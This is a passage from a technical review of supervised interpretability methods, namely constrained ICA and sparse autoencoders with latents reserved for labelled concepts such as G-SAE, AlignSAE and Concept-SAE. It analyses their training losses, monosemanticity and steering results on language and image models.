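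ICA Lens also doesn't have to find a particular source. If an activation contains 768 non-Gaussian sources, a random row has an overlap of about 0.12 with the nearest one, over three times its typical overlap with a given source. Someone looking for toxicity cannot rely on this larger overlap, because the nearest source will usually be one other than toxicity.

Experiments on images give some support to the first explanation. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on patches of photographs and found that it was stuck with 2d samples but made clear progress with 2d² samples, far fewer than their theory requires. They attribute this to images being strongly non-Gaussian, and perhaps also to large random fluctuations at these sizes. They did not test language-model activations.

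### Competition between components

The theory above covers one row, but parallel FastICA updates hundreds at once and keeps them perpendicular. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) analyses how rows interfere with each other in an algorithm that takes a small gradient step after each sample and then makes the rows perpendicular again.

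The rows learn almost independently if each starts with a large overlap with a different source. Two rows that start out pointing towards the same source compete. In one simulation, both rows moved towards the second source, one reached it, and the other then had to move away from it before it could converge on the first. Competition slowed convergence and required smaller learning steps.

A single row can also overlap with two sources. Genç and colleagues find that, in kurtosis-based learning, the row converges to the source with the larger product of kurtosis and squared overlap. The same product determines where ICA-R moves from the output closest to its reference.

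Their results do not transfer directly to ICA Lens because they assume a small, fixed number of sources and substantial overlaps at the start, whereas ICA Lens fits up to 2,304 rows from random positions. FastICA also has no learning rate of the kind they study. But they observed the same two regimes when they made all rows perpendicular at once, as parallel FastICA does. Competition might therefore explain the few slow or oscillating components for which Liu and Han relaxed the convergence rule, although neither paper tests this.

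### Starting from a labelled direction

Both analyses suggest that a direction computed from labels would be a useful starting point. This is an inference, since no published experiment seems to have tested it on language-model activations. Ricci and colleagues mention a related result by Auddy and Yuan, who compute a good starting direction from unlabelled data and so reduce the number of samples FastICA needs to about d². Labels could be another way to find such a direction.

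In the earlier example with 3,000 clean labels, the target accounted for half the variance of the output closest to the labels, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.7 instead of 0.036. With κ = 3 and a million unlabelled tokens, the useful part of the first FastICA step is then about 1.0 long, nearly ten times the noise, and that step raises the overlap above 0.99. Even 400 clean labels would give an overlap of about 0.34, which makes the useful part about as long as the noise.

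Those figures assume that everything except the target is Gaussian, which is clearly false for language models. In the audit of layer 20 of Gemma, a component for cryptography and computer security has a kurtosis of 5.4, and one for numbers above ten has a kurtosis of 40. Suppose the starting direction has an overlap of 0.5 with the cryptography component. By the product rule, a search based on kurtosis would move to the numbers component instead if the starting direction's overlap with it exceeded 0.18. Labelled examples of cryptography could easily contain enough numbers to produce that overlap. The log cosh function used by ICA Lens gives less weight to extreme values, which should reduce this risk but not remove it.

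### Adding a reference to the pipeline

A constrained version of ICA Lens could keep most of the existing steps. The design below is also an inference. It combines the published pipeline with the constraints from ICA-R and ICE, and has not been tested.

The reference must come from the same normalised activations as the fit. The analyst would therefore divide every labelled activation by its length before taking the difference of means, a. Whitening turns this writing vector into

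q = Ka / ‖Ka‖

Reading and writing vectors coincide in whitened coordinates, so q can serve directly as the starting value of the first row, u₁. If the reference is a signal r instead of a direction, E{zr}, rescaled to length one, takes the place of q. A reading vector w needs a different conversion, (K⁻¹)ᵀw, again followed by rescaling. (These formulas apply when the fit keeps all d components.)

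The dot product of two rows is also the correlation between their outputs. A minimum correlation c with the reference output therefore confines u₁ to a cone around q. Each iteration could then run as follows:

1. Apply the FastICA step to u₁ and rescale it to length one.
2. If u₁·q is below c, move u₁ back to the edge of the cone by setting it to cq + √(1 − c²)t, where t is the direction of the part of u₁ perpendicular to q.
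3. Apply the FastICA step to the free rows, subtract their projections onto u₁, and make them perpendicular to each other.

The order matters because parallel FastICA normally adjusts all rows together to make them perpendicular, which could push u₁ out of the cone. With this order, only the free rows are adjusted.

Setting c = 1 fixes the first row at q, while dropping the second step makes q only a starting point. Fixing the row would also make the free components less accurate if q were wrong. The confounded direction (1.3, 0.4) is 17 degrees from a₁ in the original coordinates, but 27 degrees from the correct row after whitening. The second row must be perpendicular to the first, so it is also off by 27 degrees, and 20% of its variance comes from the named concept. In a full activation, the free rows would share this error.

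The convergence rule also needs to change. For GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile rule allows about 38 of the 768 components to remain unstable, and the target could be one of them. A constrained pipeline should therefore check the first row separately, and confirm that it has settled inside the cone, because a row held at the edge may otherwise move toward another source.

After the fit, the first row of the reading map WK is the concept's reading vector, and the first column of the writing map is its writing vector. The angle between the writing vector and the reference a shows how far the data have moved the concept's direction from that reference. To steer with the writing vector, the analyst would have to multiply the edit by the length of the token's original activation, because the fit used normalised activations.

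One baseline is to run ICA Lens without a constraint and pick the component that best matches the labels, as sparse probing does with k = 1. If that component matches the concept well, a constraint adds little. A constraint is more likely to help with a broad, weakly non-Gaussian concept that a random start misses. If the concept is a mixture of several independent sources, like the meanings of "bank", a loose constraint would probably let the first row move to one of them, while a tight one would keep the mixture and distort the free rows.

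## Sparse autoencoders with latents reserved for labelled concepts

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents and still lack one for the concept someone wants to study. Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this often happens in SAEs for vision-language models. One remedy, which researchers have tried on language-model activations, is to reserve a latent for the concept before training and use labels to tie that latent to the concept.

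### Reserved and free latents

The encoder produces a code in two parts, z = (z_c, z_f). The part z_c has one reserved latent for each named concept, and z_f has the free latents, usually thousands of them. The decoder rebuilds the activation from both:

x̂ = D_c z_c + D_f z_f + b

Training keeps the code sparse while minimising the reconstruction error plus a label loss, which is small when the reserved latents agree with the labels. The label loss therefore gives the concept's latent a known position and sign. The labels act like the reference signal in constrained independent component analysis, but the constraint is a weighted penalty instead of a threshold.

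The label loss depends only on the encoder, so it trains the reserved latent's reading vector. Only the reconstruction error directly affects the latent's writing vector.

Free latents are useful even when only the named concept is of interest. If the code for the two-source example had a single latent, the reconstruction error would pull it towards the 27-degree line of greatest variance. A free latent that accounts for s₂ removes this pull. Confounded labels, however, would still shift the reading vector from (1, −0.75) towards (1, −0.125), and the reconstruction error would not prevent this because the two latents together could still rebuild the activation perfectly. Only the sparsity requirement might counteract the shift, because a latent that also responds to s₂ is active more often than necessary.

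*Concept-SAE* (2025) supervises where in an image a concept appears. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains only a decoder, using a concept structure defined in advance.

### How G-SAE trains its reserved latents

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, call their version a guided SAE, or G-SAE. They tested it mainly on Llama 3 8B, a language model whose activations have 4,096 entries, and took the activations after the model's 3rd or 11th block. The code has 24,576 latents:

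h = W_enc x + b_enc

f = Sigmoid(TopK(h))

TopK keeps the 2,048 largest entries of h. The sigmoid maps them to values between 0 and 1, so a latent can be compared directly with a yes/no label. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the code is sparse only if the discarded entries stay at zero. About 8% of the latents are active on each token, which is a lot for a sparse code.

G-SAE has a reconstruction loss and a conditioning loss:

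L_r = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖²

L_c = −(1/C) Σᵢ [yᵢ log fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ)]

Here C is the number of reserved latents and yᵢ is the label for concept i. L_c applies the logistic regression loss to each reserved latent separately, so a token can have several concepts or none. Training minimises L_r + L_c. Dividing the reconstruction error by ‖x‖² puts it on a scale where it can be added to L_c without a separate weight. Neither term penalises the free latents for representing the labelled concepts too.

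Härle and colleagues used three labelled datasets. RealToxicityPrompts contains toxic and non-toxic text. A Shakespeare dataset pairs original lines with modern versions, which comes close to the matched pairs that remove confounders. pii-masking-300k has word-level labels for 24 kinds of personal information, such as phone numbers and addresses.

The toxicity and Shakespeare labels apply to whole texts, so every token gets the label of its text. Even "please" is labelled toxic if it occurs in a toxic sentence. Härle and colleagues expect such tokens to average out, since they also occur in non-toxic text. But in their printed examples, the latent reserved for toxicity is active throughout toxic sentences, while G-SAE's second-best latent for toxicity is active only on swear words. This suggests that the reserved latent learned the text's label. A latent trained this way can pick up anything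 else that distinguishes toxic texts from others, such as their subject.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A latent is monosemantic if it represents one concept and nothing else. Härle and colleagues measure this with the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which uses decision trees to predict the concept from the latents. It has three ingredients:

- Capacity, acc₀, is the accuracy of the best single latent.
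- Local disentanglement is 2(acc₀ − acc₁), where acc₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after removal of the first. It equals 1 if accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, the level of random guessing.
- Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over acc₀ as the tree grows and uses more latents. It equals 1 if the extra latents add nothing.

The score for one concept is

FMS@1 = acc₀ × (local + global) / 2

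For several concepts, it is the average of their scores. FMS@5 is the same except that the local term removes the best five latents.

Härle and colleagues illustrate the score with a public SAE for Llama 3 8B trained without labels. Averaged over three datasets, its capacity is 0.75, its local score 0.10 and its global score 0.79. The local score is low because removing the best latent lowers accuracy by only five percentage points, so other latents carry nearly the same information. The formula gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79)/2 = 0.33 for these averages. The reported value is 0.34, which matches the average of the SAE's scores on the individual datasets (0.42 for toxicity, 0.37 for Shakespeare and 0.24 for personal information).

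The global term is less informative than it looks, because accuracy can't exceed 1. With a capacity of 0.75, the average gain is therefore at most 0.25 and the global score is at least 0.75, so a value of 0.79 is close to the worst possible.

The low end of the scale is also misleading, because the FMS would be 0.25 rather than 0 if no latent carried any information about the concept. Capacity would be 0.5, the local score 0 and the global score 1. Härle and colleagues also report a version with a harmonic mean, which would be zero in this case, but they prefer the ordinary average because the harmonic mean is unstable when one term is near zero.

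### Detecting toxicity, writing style and personal information

The main baseline was a standard SAE that Härle and colleagues trained on the same data without the conditioning loss. The fourth column of the table is derived from the published local scores.

| Concept | SAE | Accuracy of best latent | Accuracy of next-best latent | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Standard | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
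| Toxicity | G-SAE | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Standard | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | G-SAE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Personal information (average of 24) | Standard | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Personal information (average of 24) | G-SAE | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

For all 26 concepts, the best latent in G-SAE was the one reserved for that concept. The standard SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of that one latent, and more than 750 for IP addresses, usernames and phone numbers. For a username in one test sentence, the standard SAE's username and email address latents were either both active or both inactive, whereas in G-SAE only the username latent was active.

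Over the three datasets, the average FMS@1 rises from 0.27 to 0.52. The harmonic mean rises from 0.03 to 0.38, so the claim "twice as monosemantic" depends on the choice of average.

The label loss added a good latent for each concept, but the fourth column shows that it didn't remove the concept from the other latents. With the reserved latent excluded, the best remaining latent in G-SAE predicts each concept slightly better than the best latent in the standard SAE. This is harmless for measuring toxicity, but setting the reserved latent to zero would leave much of the information about toxicity in place. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is hard to isolate because it combines narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity, and that labelling these separately might help.

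The standard SAE is also a weak baseline, because it was trained only on the small labelled datasets. The public SAE from the worked example was trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text without labels, and on toxicity its capacity of 0.79 and FMS@1 of 0.42 are both higher than G-SAE's. G-SAE scores much higher on the other two datasets.

Härle and colleagues then fine-tuned the public SAE with the conditioning loss, which took only a few million tokens. Its FMS@1 rose to about 0.5 for toxicity, up to 0.46 for Shakespeare and up to 0.33 for personal information. They also replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and scored how well the model still predicted text, where 1 means no decline. The score fell from 0.991 to about 0.98 for toxicity and Shakespeare, and to between 0.88 and 0.95 for personal information. G-SAEs trained from scratch scored only 0.69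 to 0.81. Fine-tuning an existing SAE therefore looks better for anyone who also needs the free latents.

All these comparisons are between SAEs. A linear probe trained on the raw activations with the labels would be harder to beat, judging by the evaluations that Peng and colleagues review.

### Steering with the reserved latent

To steer the language model, Härle and colleagues add the reserved latent's decoder column d to the activation:

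x′ = x + αβγd, with β = ‖x‖ / ‖d‖

The factor β scales the column to the activation's length, so α = −0.4, the setting for toxicity, moves the activation by 40% of its length. The factor γ is 1 when steering a single concept. With several concepts, γ equals the latent's value f when reducing a concept and 1 − f when increasing it, so the edit is small when little change is needed.

The success rate is the average of a concept score and a language quality score. For the concepts, the automated rater Perspective API scores toxicity, a trained classifier scores Shakespearean style, and a detection tool counts the remaining privacy violations. A larger Llama model scores language quality.

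| Task | No steering | PreADD | Model Arithmetic | DiffVec | ICV | Standard SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Shakespeare | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both together | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Personal information | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

PreADD and Model Arithmetic combine the model's outputs under different prompts, and Model Arithmetic also uses a classifier. ICV and DiffVec add a steering vector computed from labelled examples. On toxicity, these two come within 0.01 of G-SAE, and DiffVec ties it when both concepts are steered together. They used far fewer labels, between 20 and 192 samples per task, while G-SAE trained on each dataset for 100 passes. The results therefore don't show that a reserved latent would give a better writing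 vector than a simple difference between labelled examples if both used the same data.

G-SAE leads most clearly on Shakespearean style and personal information. Without steering, the reduction in privacy violations is zero by definition, so the success rate of 0.41 implies a quality score of 0.82. If quality stayed at that level, G-SAE's success rate of 0.53 would correspond to about 24% fewer violations, compared with 12% for the standard SAE and 2% for ICV and DiffVec.

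Härle and colleagues attribute the improvement to γ, but γ can explain only the results with several concepts, because it is fixed at 1 when toxicity or Shakespeare is the only concept.

The method also reduced toxicity by 86% to 93% in four models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Grammar and spelling worsened by about 1% in three of them, but by 12% in the largest, Llama 3 70B.

### AlignSAE's two stages and three extra losses

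Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNSAE*, add a loss meant to keep the concept out of the free latents. They tested the method on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. These six relations are the named concepts, so the latent for birth city should be active when a question asks where someone was born, whatever the city. The SAE has six reserved latents and 10,000 free ones, and takes as input the activation at the last token of the question.

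Training has two stages. The SAE first learns without labels, from the reconstruction error and an L1 sparsity penalty alone. Three further losses then reshape it:

L_align = CE(softmax(z_c), relation)

L_⊥ = ‖corr(z_c, z_f)‖²

L_val = CE(softmax(V(z_c)), answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. Each of the three terms has its own weight in the total loss, and the language model stays frozen throughout.

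The binding loss L_align trains the SAE to make the latent for the relation in the question the most active of the six. The softmax turns the six values into shares that add up to 1, so the loss is suitable only if every question involves exactly one of the relations. Unlike G-SAE's conditioning loss, L_align can't be used unchanged for a single concept such as toxicity, because the softmax of one number is always 1 and the loss would be zero whatever the latent's value.

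The decorrelation loss L_⊥ sums the squared correlations between every reserved latent and every free latent. With 10,000 free latents, that makes 60,000 correlations. The loss is meant to stop the free latents from duplicating the concept.

The value loss L_val trains a small additional network, V, to predict the answer to the question from the reserved latents alone. This pushes the latents to carry the information the model needs for its answer, but it also makes them less pure. There are only six relations but 341 universities, so V can predict the right university only if the latents' strengths also vary with the person. This variation is leakage into the target component under the definition used here, and the training objective rewards it.

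### Binding and swaps at layer 6

Yang and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Diagonal accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct reserved latent is the most active, averaged over the relations. Picking a reserved latent at random would give 0.167.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal accuracy | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Swap success | 0.040 | 0.847 |
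| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.0000653 | 0.0742 |

At layer 6, the correct latent was the most active for 91.2% of questions from templates that were not in the SAE's training data. These templates use different key words, such as "alma mater" instead of "college", so the latents did not depend only on the wording of the training questions.

Layer 0 probably does badly because every question ends in a question mark, and the activation at that token does not yet contain much information about the rest of the question. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger reconstruction error at layer 6 to forcing concepts into single latents. Some of the increase may just come from larger activations, since activations usually grow with depth in GPT-2 and the error is not divided by ‖x‖², unlike in G-SAE.

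The swap test checks whether a reserved latent's decoder column works as a writing vector. Yang and colleagues ask about one relation and add the column for another relation to the activation, multiplied by a strength α. The swap succeeds if the model gives the same person's correct answer for the new relation. In one case a question about a birth date would normally produce "24, March, 1964", but adding the column for university changed the answer to Wesleyan University, which was correct for that person. (An appendix describes a slightly different edit, which also switches off the original latent and replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.)

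Over 1,000 swaps at layer 6, the success rate was 0.54 at α = 1, 0.85 at α = 2 and 0.23 at α = 10. Many failures still gave an answer of the right type. For example, a swap from university to major produced "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy. Counting successes and failures together, the answer had the right type in 96% of swaps at α = 2 and 87% at α = 10, so the stronger edit was worse at producing both the correct answer and the right type of answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger edits control the type of answer more reliably, based on the share of failures with the right type, which rose from 75% at α = 2 to 83% at α = 10. But that share leaves out the successes, and there were five times as many failures at α = 10.

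Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between relations and latents results from the supervision. The binding loss forces each relation onto its own latent, so the match is not evidence that GPT-2 stores the relations as six separate units. They report that a standard SAE spreads each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, while AlignSAE uses about one. But their measure covers only the reserved latents in AlignSAE, so it can't exceed six and would miss any copy of a relation among the free latents.

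AlignSAE does less well on a second measure, the mutual information gap. This is the difference between the information that the most informative latent and the second most informative latent each provide about a relation, divided by the total uncertainty about the relation. AlignSAE scores 0.173 and the standard SAE scores zero. If exactly one latent were active for each of six equally common relations, the score would be about 0.93. The two results are compatible because the binding loss only requires the right latent to have a much higher activation than the others, which can still vary in ways that provide information about the relation.

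### What fails without each loss

Yang and colleagues removed the three losses one at a time. They report each version's swap success at the strength that suited it best.

| Version | Correct latent on unseen templates | Swap success | Strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No value loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

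Without the binding loss, nothing links a particular latent to a particular relation, so both results collapse.

Without the decorrelation loss, the latents still detect the relation fairly well, but swaps almost never work. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage into the free latents. The two-source example shows how this could happen. Suppose the reserved latent and a free latent both read s₁ exactly. If the reserved latent's decoder column is d and the free latent's is a₁ − d, their contributions add up to a₁s₁ for any vector d. The reserved latent would then detect s₁ perfectly, but its decoder column could point in any direction. The swaps probably don't fail just because the column is too short, since a higher strength would fix that and Yang and colleagues tried strengths up to 1,000.

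Decorrelation doesn't protect against confounded labels and can make the writing vector worse. If the reserved latent reads s₁ + 0.5s₂ and is uncorrelated with the free latents, its lowest-error decoder column points along (1.3, 0.4). Without the decorrelation constraint, a free latent could read s₂, and the best column for the reserved latent would then be a₁.

The result without the value loss is hard to explain. The binding loss was still applied and should have been enough to train a classifier, but the latents' reading vectors detected the relation no better than chance. Their writing vectors, the decoder columns, still produced the right answer in 72% of swaps, but only at 50 times the usual strength.

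Yang and colleagues also skipped the unsupervised stage and trained with all the losses from the start. The reconstruction error rose by 61% and the sparsity penalty became almost 13 times as large, but binding accuracy changed by less than 2%. So the unsupervised stage mainly benefits the free latents, and the labels can bind the reserved latents to their concepts without it.

### Questions with two steps

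In a harder task, the model must combine two relations, as in "Who is the friend of the mentor of Avery?" It first outputs the person in between, then the final answer. The dataset has 20 relations and 60 people, and the SAE has 20 reserved latents and 100,000 free ones. The correct latent was the most active for every question at both steps, but swaps at a strength of about 50 succeeded in only 7.86% of cases. With a standard SAE, swaps succeeded in 1.5% to 2.7% of cases, roughly the rate expected from random guessing among 60 people.

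Yang and colleagues suggest that the swap fails because it changes the activation at only one token in one layer, while the model's answer also depends on all the earlier tokens. Detection was 100% but control was below 8%, which clearly shows that a concept can be detectable in the activations without being easy to control.

They also compared AlignSAE with a linear probe that identified the relation with nearly 100% accuracy. To steer with the probe, they subtracted its weights for the original relation and added its weights for the new one. AlignSAE succeeded more often at swapping relations. But a probe's weights are a reading vector, so the comparison mostly confirms that a writing vector is better for steering. The difference of means, or the pattern computed from the probe's weights, would be a fairer baseline.

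Yang and colleagues also used the reserved latents to track GPT-2's training. On this task the model shows grokking, a sudden improvement on new questions long after it has learned the training questions. At the first step, the correct latent was the most active for 38.4% of questions after 10 passes through the data and for 100% after 40. Accuracy on new questions improved later, so the relation was readable in the activations before the model could use it reliably. An ordinary probe might have revealed the same delay.

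### Beyond templates and six relations

All of these tests used simple questions built from templates. Yang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new phrasings, such as a request for the calendar date "that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival". They left these out of the main experiments because GPT-2 often couldn't answer the rephrased questions.

The small model also makes side effects of steering harder to detect. Yang and colleagues gave the biography model neutral openings such as "Once upon a time", and another language model rated the continuations from 1 to 5. Fluency was 2.0 without steering and 2.1 with it, but a score of 2.0 has little room to fall. Coherence was about 1, the lowest rating, in both cases.

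A larger test used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts from an online encyclopaedic database, with questions written by a GPT model. The correct latent was the most active for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with unseen templates or people, compared with about 1% by chance. The two weakest relations had only four and six training subjects. The test covered detection and reconstruction but not swaps, so it is unknown whether the writing vectors still work with that many concepts.

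## Designs that fix a concept's code or position in advance

G-SAE and AlignSAE use a loss to tie a latent to a concept, so training can sacrifice some agreement with the labels for better reconstruction, or the reverse. Four other designs fix more of the concept's representation in advance. Three of them analyse the activations of an already trained network. The fourth, from *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025), trains the network itself to keep a concept in a chosen direction.

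| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned | Place for unlabelled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only supervised SAE | Which code entries are zero | The other entries and the decoder | None |
| SAE with presence and location labels | Where each concept appears | Reserved latents, then free latents | Free latents |
| Concept bottleneck SAE | Part of a trained SAE and a list of missing concepts | Vectors for the missing concepts | Latents kept from the trained SAE |
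| Concept anchoring | The concept's direction | The network's own weights | The rest of the layer |

### A code whose zeros come from labels

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* drops the encoder. Each concept has a block of d entries in the code. The block is zero for every input that lacks the concept. For inputs that have it, the block holds values that training learns, and these values are the same for all of them. Training minimises

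‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

where the columns of X are the activations, the columns of Y are their codes, W is the decoder and σ is a function such as ReLU. The labels already make the code sparse, so the loss has no sparsity penalty.

A concept's block has the same values wherever the concept occurs, so it always adds the same vector, b, to the reconstruction. Training is then equivalent to a linear regression of the activations on the yes/no labels, and b is the concept's estimated writing vector. The block's size, d, doesn't affect the best possible fit, since a single positive entry can produce any b. The team used d = 10 and suggests that a larger d might separate concepts more finely, but extra entries could improve the fit only if their values varied between inputs.

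The regression fits all the labelled concepts together, so it can correct errors like (1.3, 0.4) in the two-source example, which the difference of means cannot. It can correct only for confounders that someone has labelled.

The code has no entries for unlabelled signals. Signals unrelated to the labels stay mixed together in the reconstruction error, and signals that tend to accompany a labelled concept contaminate its writing vector. The design also discards differences in the concept's strength within each class. Suppose the classes are equally common and the mean of s₁ is two within-class standard deviations higher in the labelled class. Half of the variance of s₁ is then within the classes, and that half stays in the reconstruction error.

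The design provides no reading vector, so it can't detect a concept in a new input. The team also describes, but did not train, a version that multiplies an encoder's output by a mask of zeros and ones built from the labels. A concept's strength could then vary between inputs, but a new input would still need labels to supply its mask.

### Recombining concepts in image prompts

The team tested the decoder-only version on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. They used about 1,500 prompts describing a person's hair, eyes, pose, surroundings and belongings. The activations were the outputs of the model's text encoder, about 1.3 million numbers per prompt. Training took 12 minutes on one GPU.

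The researchers left certain combinations out of the training prompts. In some settings, such as on horseback, the prompts included characters with brown hair and blue eyes but none with blond hair and blue eyes. The researchers took a brown-haired character's code, set the block for brown hair to zero and filled in the block for blond hair. Stable Diffusion then generated an image from the decoded result. They inspected more than 50 such images, and the hair colour was correct in all of them. They also removed a gun from a character's hands, replaced it with a coffee, and swapped the coffee for a cola.

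The decoder just adds vectors, so it can produce any combination. The experiment therefore tests whether Stable Diffusion handles the sum like the encoding of a real prompt, much as the test with the elephant and the pink ball examined addition in an image model. The team acknowledges that hair colour may be an easy case. It is also the second word in every prompt printed in the paper, so swapping it probably changes many of the same numbers each time.

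Removing a concept is harder to justify than swapping two. If every prompt names one hair colour and one eye colour, adding the same vector to every hair colour's vector and subtracting it from every eye colour's vector leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The data therefore determine the difference between blond and brown, but not the vector for blond alone. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the image, and the team did not compare its edits with those made by existing methods.

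### Labels for presence and location

*Concept-SAE* keeps an encoder and adds free latents, which the paper calls free tokens. It was designed for image models, where a label can show both whether and where a concept appears. For a concept such as a beard, a vision-language model judges whether one is present, and a segmentation model produces a mask of its location. If the vision-language model finds no beard, the method sets the mask to zero.

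Training has three stages:

1. The concept encoder learns to predict a presence score and a location mask for each concept from the network's activations.
2. With that encoder frozen, a concept decoder learns to rebuild the activations from the scores and masks.
3. With both frozen, 36 free latents and their decoder learn to supply what the concept decoder missed, under a sparsity penalty.

Freezing prevents the reconstruction error from changing what the reserved latents mean. The free latents then train like those of an ordinary SAE, on whatever remains unexplained. However, fitting the reserved latents first assigns any shared variation to the named concepts. Suppose s₁ and s₂ in the two-source example have a correlation of 0.5. The best reconstruction from s₁ alone then uses the direction a₁ + 0.5a₂, or (1.3, 0.4), even if the encoder measures s₁ perfectly. To complete the activation,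 a free latent must add a₂(s₂ − 0.5s₁), which includes the concept s₁ with its sign reversed. Training both parts together could instead give s₁ and s₂ their own writing vectors.

The paper calls the concept and free parts orthogonal, but none of its losses requires them to be. Its evidence that the free latents still represent meaningful features is a few examples chosen by manual search.

The evidence on location is more quantitative. The researchers trained the system on facial concepts alone, using celebrity photographs from CelebA, and measured how well the concept part rebuilt ResNet-18's activations inside and outside the face. Across three early layers, the error in the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times the error in the face. The ratio was between 0.98 and 1.02 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a pair of vectors. But that model learned only from presence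 labels, so the comparison mainly shows the value of the outlines.

The researchers also edited the concept scores of misclassified faces. Raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" fixed errors where men were classified as women, and lowering them fixed errors where women were classified as men. Changing the scores therefore controlled the output, but the researchers had to know the correct answer to decide whether to raise or lower the scores.

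They also used the scores to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. Their detector uses entropy to measure how uncertain the concept scores are. It achieved an AUC of 0.87 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and beat six other detectors. The result for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, is puzzling. The AUC was 0.869, yet average entropy at the layer used was 0.186 for adversarial images and 0.185 for ordinary ones. With averages that close, this AUC is possible only if entropy varied very little between images or had very uneven distributions.

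The method suits concepts that occupy a definite part of the input. For text, labels on individual words, like those G-SAE used for personal information, could serve as the outlines. Toxicity that depends on a whole sentence would be harder to label this way.

### Adding missing concepts to a trained SAE

Kulkarni starts from a pretrained SAE, removes its least useful latents and adds a block of latents for concepts the SAE lacks. The main experiments used an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the image encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA.

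A latent's utility is the sum of its interpretability and steerability scores. To measure interpretability, the tool CLIP-Dissect compares the latent's activations over many images with the scores that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, gives each concept name. The best-matching name becomes the latent's label, and the strength of the match is the interpretability score. To measure steerability, Kulkarni sets the latent to a high value while LLaVA describes a blank white image in one word. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the label.

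Only 18.8% of the latents were above average on both interpretability and steerability. Since 38.7% were above average on interpretability and 43.9% on steerability, about 17% would be above average on both if the scores were unrelated. A latent's interpretability is therefore a weak predictor of whether it can steer the model. The 18.8% figure depends on using the averages as thresholds, and it rises to 29% in Kulkarni's appendix when the steerability threshold is instead the average for the network's own neurons.

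The same tool shows which concepts are missing. The SAE covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two larger lists related to ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on. A concept counts as covered only if it is the best match for at least one latent. This may exaggerate the gaps in long lists, where a near-synonym can match the same latent better.

Kulkarni keeps about 30,000 latents, freezes them, and adds a linear encoder and decoder for the missing concepts. Up to five of the new latents can contribute to each reconstruction. Three losses train them in alternation:

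- The reconstruction loss trains the new encoder and decoder to restore what pruning removed.
- The interpretability loss trains the encoder to match concept scores from CLIP, so nobody has to label the images.
- The steerability loss trains the decoder. It passes the reconstruction through the concept encoder again and compares the result with CLIP's scores.

The steerability loss measures whether a concept can be read back after it has been written, but not whether the edit also changes something else. In the two-source example, the contaminated direction (1.3, 0.4) would satisfy the loss as easily as a₁. Adding this loss improved steerability by 2.9%.

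The reconstruction loss could also cause leakage into the new latents. In Kulkarni's appendix, latents with low interpretability contributed more to reconstruction on average than interpretable ones. Pruning removes many of the less interpretable latents, and the new latents have to make up for their contribution while still matching their concept names. The finished system preserves performance well, with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 73.78% using the new reconstructions, compared with 74.07% using the original SAE's. But if the concept latents help maintain that accuracy, they may carry information that their names don't describe.

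### Where the reported gains come from

Kulkarni reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the unpruned SAEs. The averages cover UnCLIP, which generates new images from existing ones, and two versions of LLaVA.

The interpretability figure combines two measures. The CLIP-Dissect score rose by 50–59%, for example from 0.154 to 0.244 on the first LLaVA model, while a measure of whether each latent responds to similar images rose by only 8–10%. The new latents were learned from CLIP's scores, which favours them on CLIP-Dissect. However, Kulkarni used a larger CLIP model for evaluation and found similar gains with several other models.

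The reported steerability gain appears to contain an arithmetic error. On the second LLaVA model, the two steerability scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, or by about 7% each. The paper reports the average gain as 14.0%, which is the sum of the two gains. Correcting this error makes the overall gain about 12.2%, with results ranging from 2.1% on UnCLIP to 27.5% on the first LLaVA model.

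The scores for the first LLaVA model show that most of the improvement comes from pruning. The last two columns give steerability when all other latents are set to zero and when they are set to their values on a white image.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability, others zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
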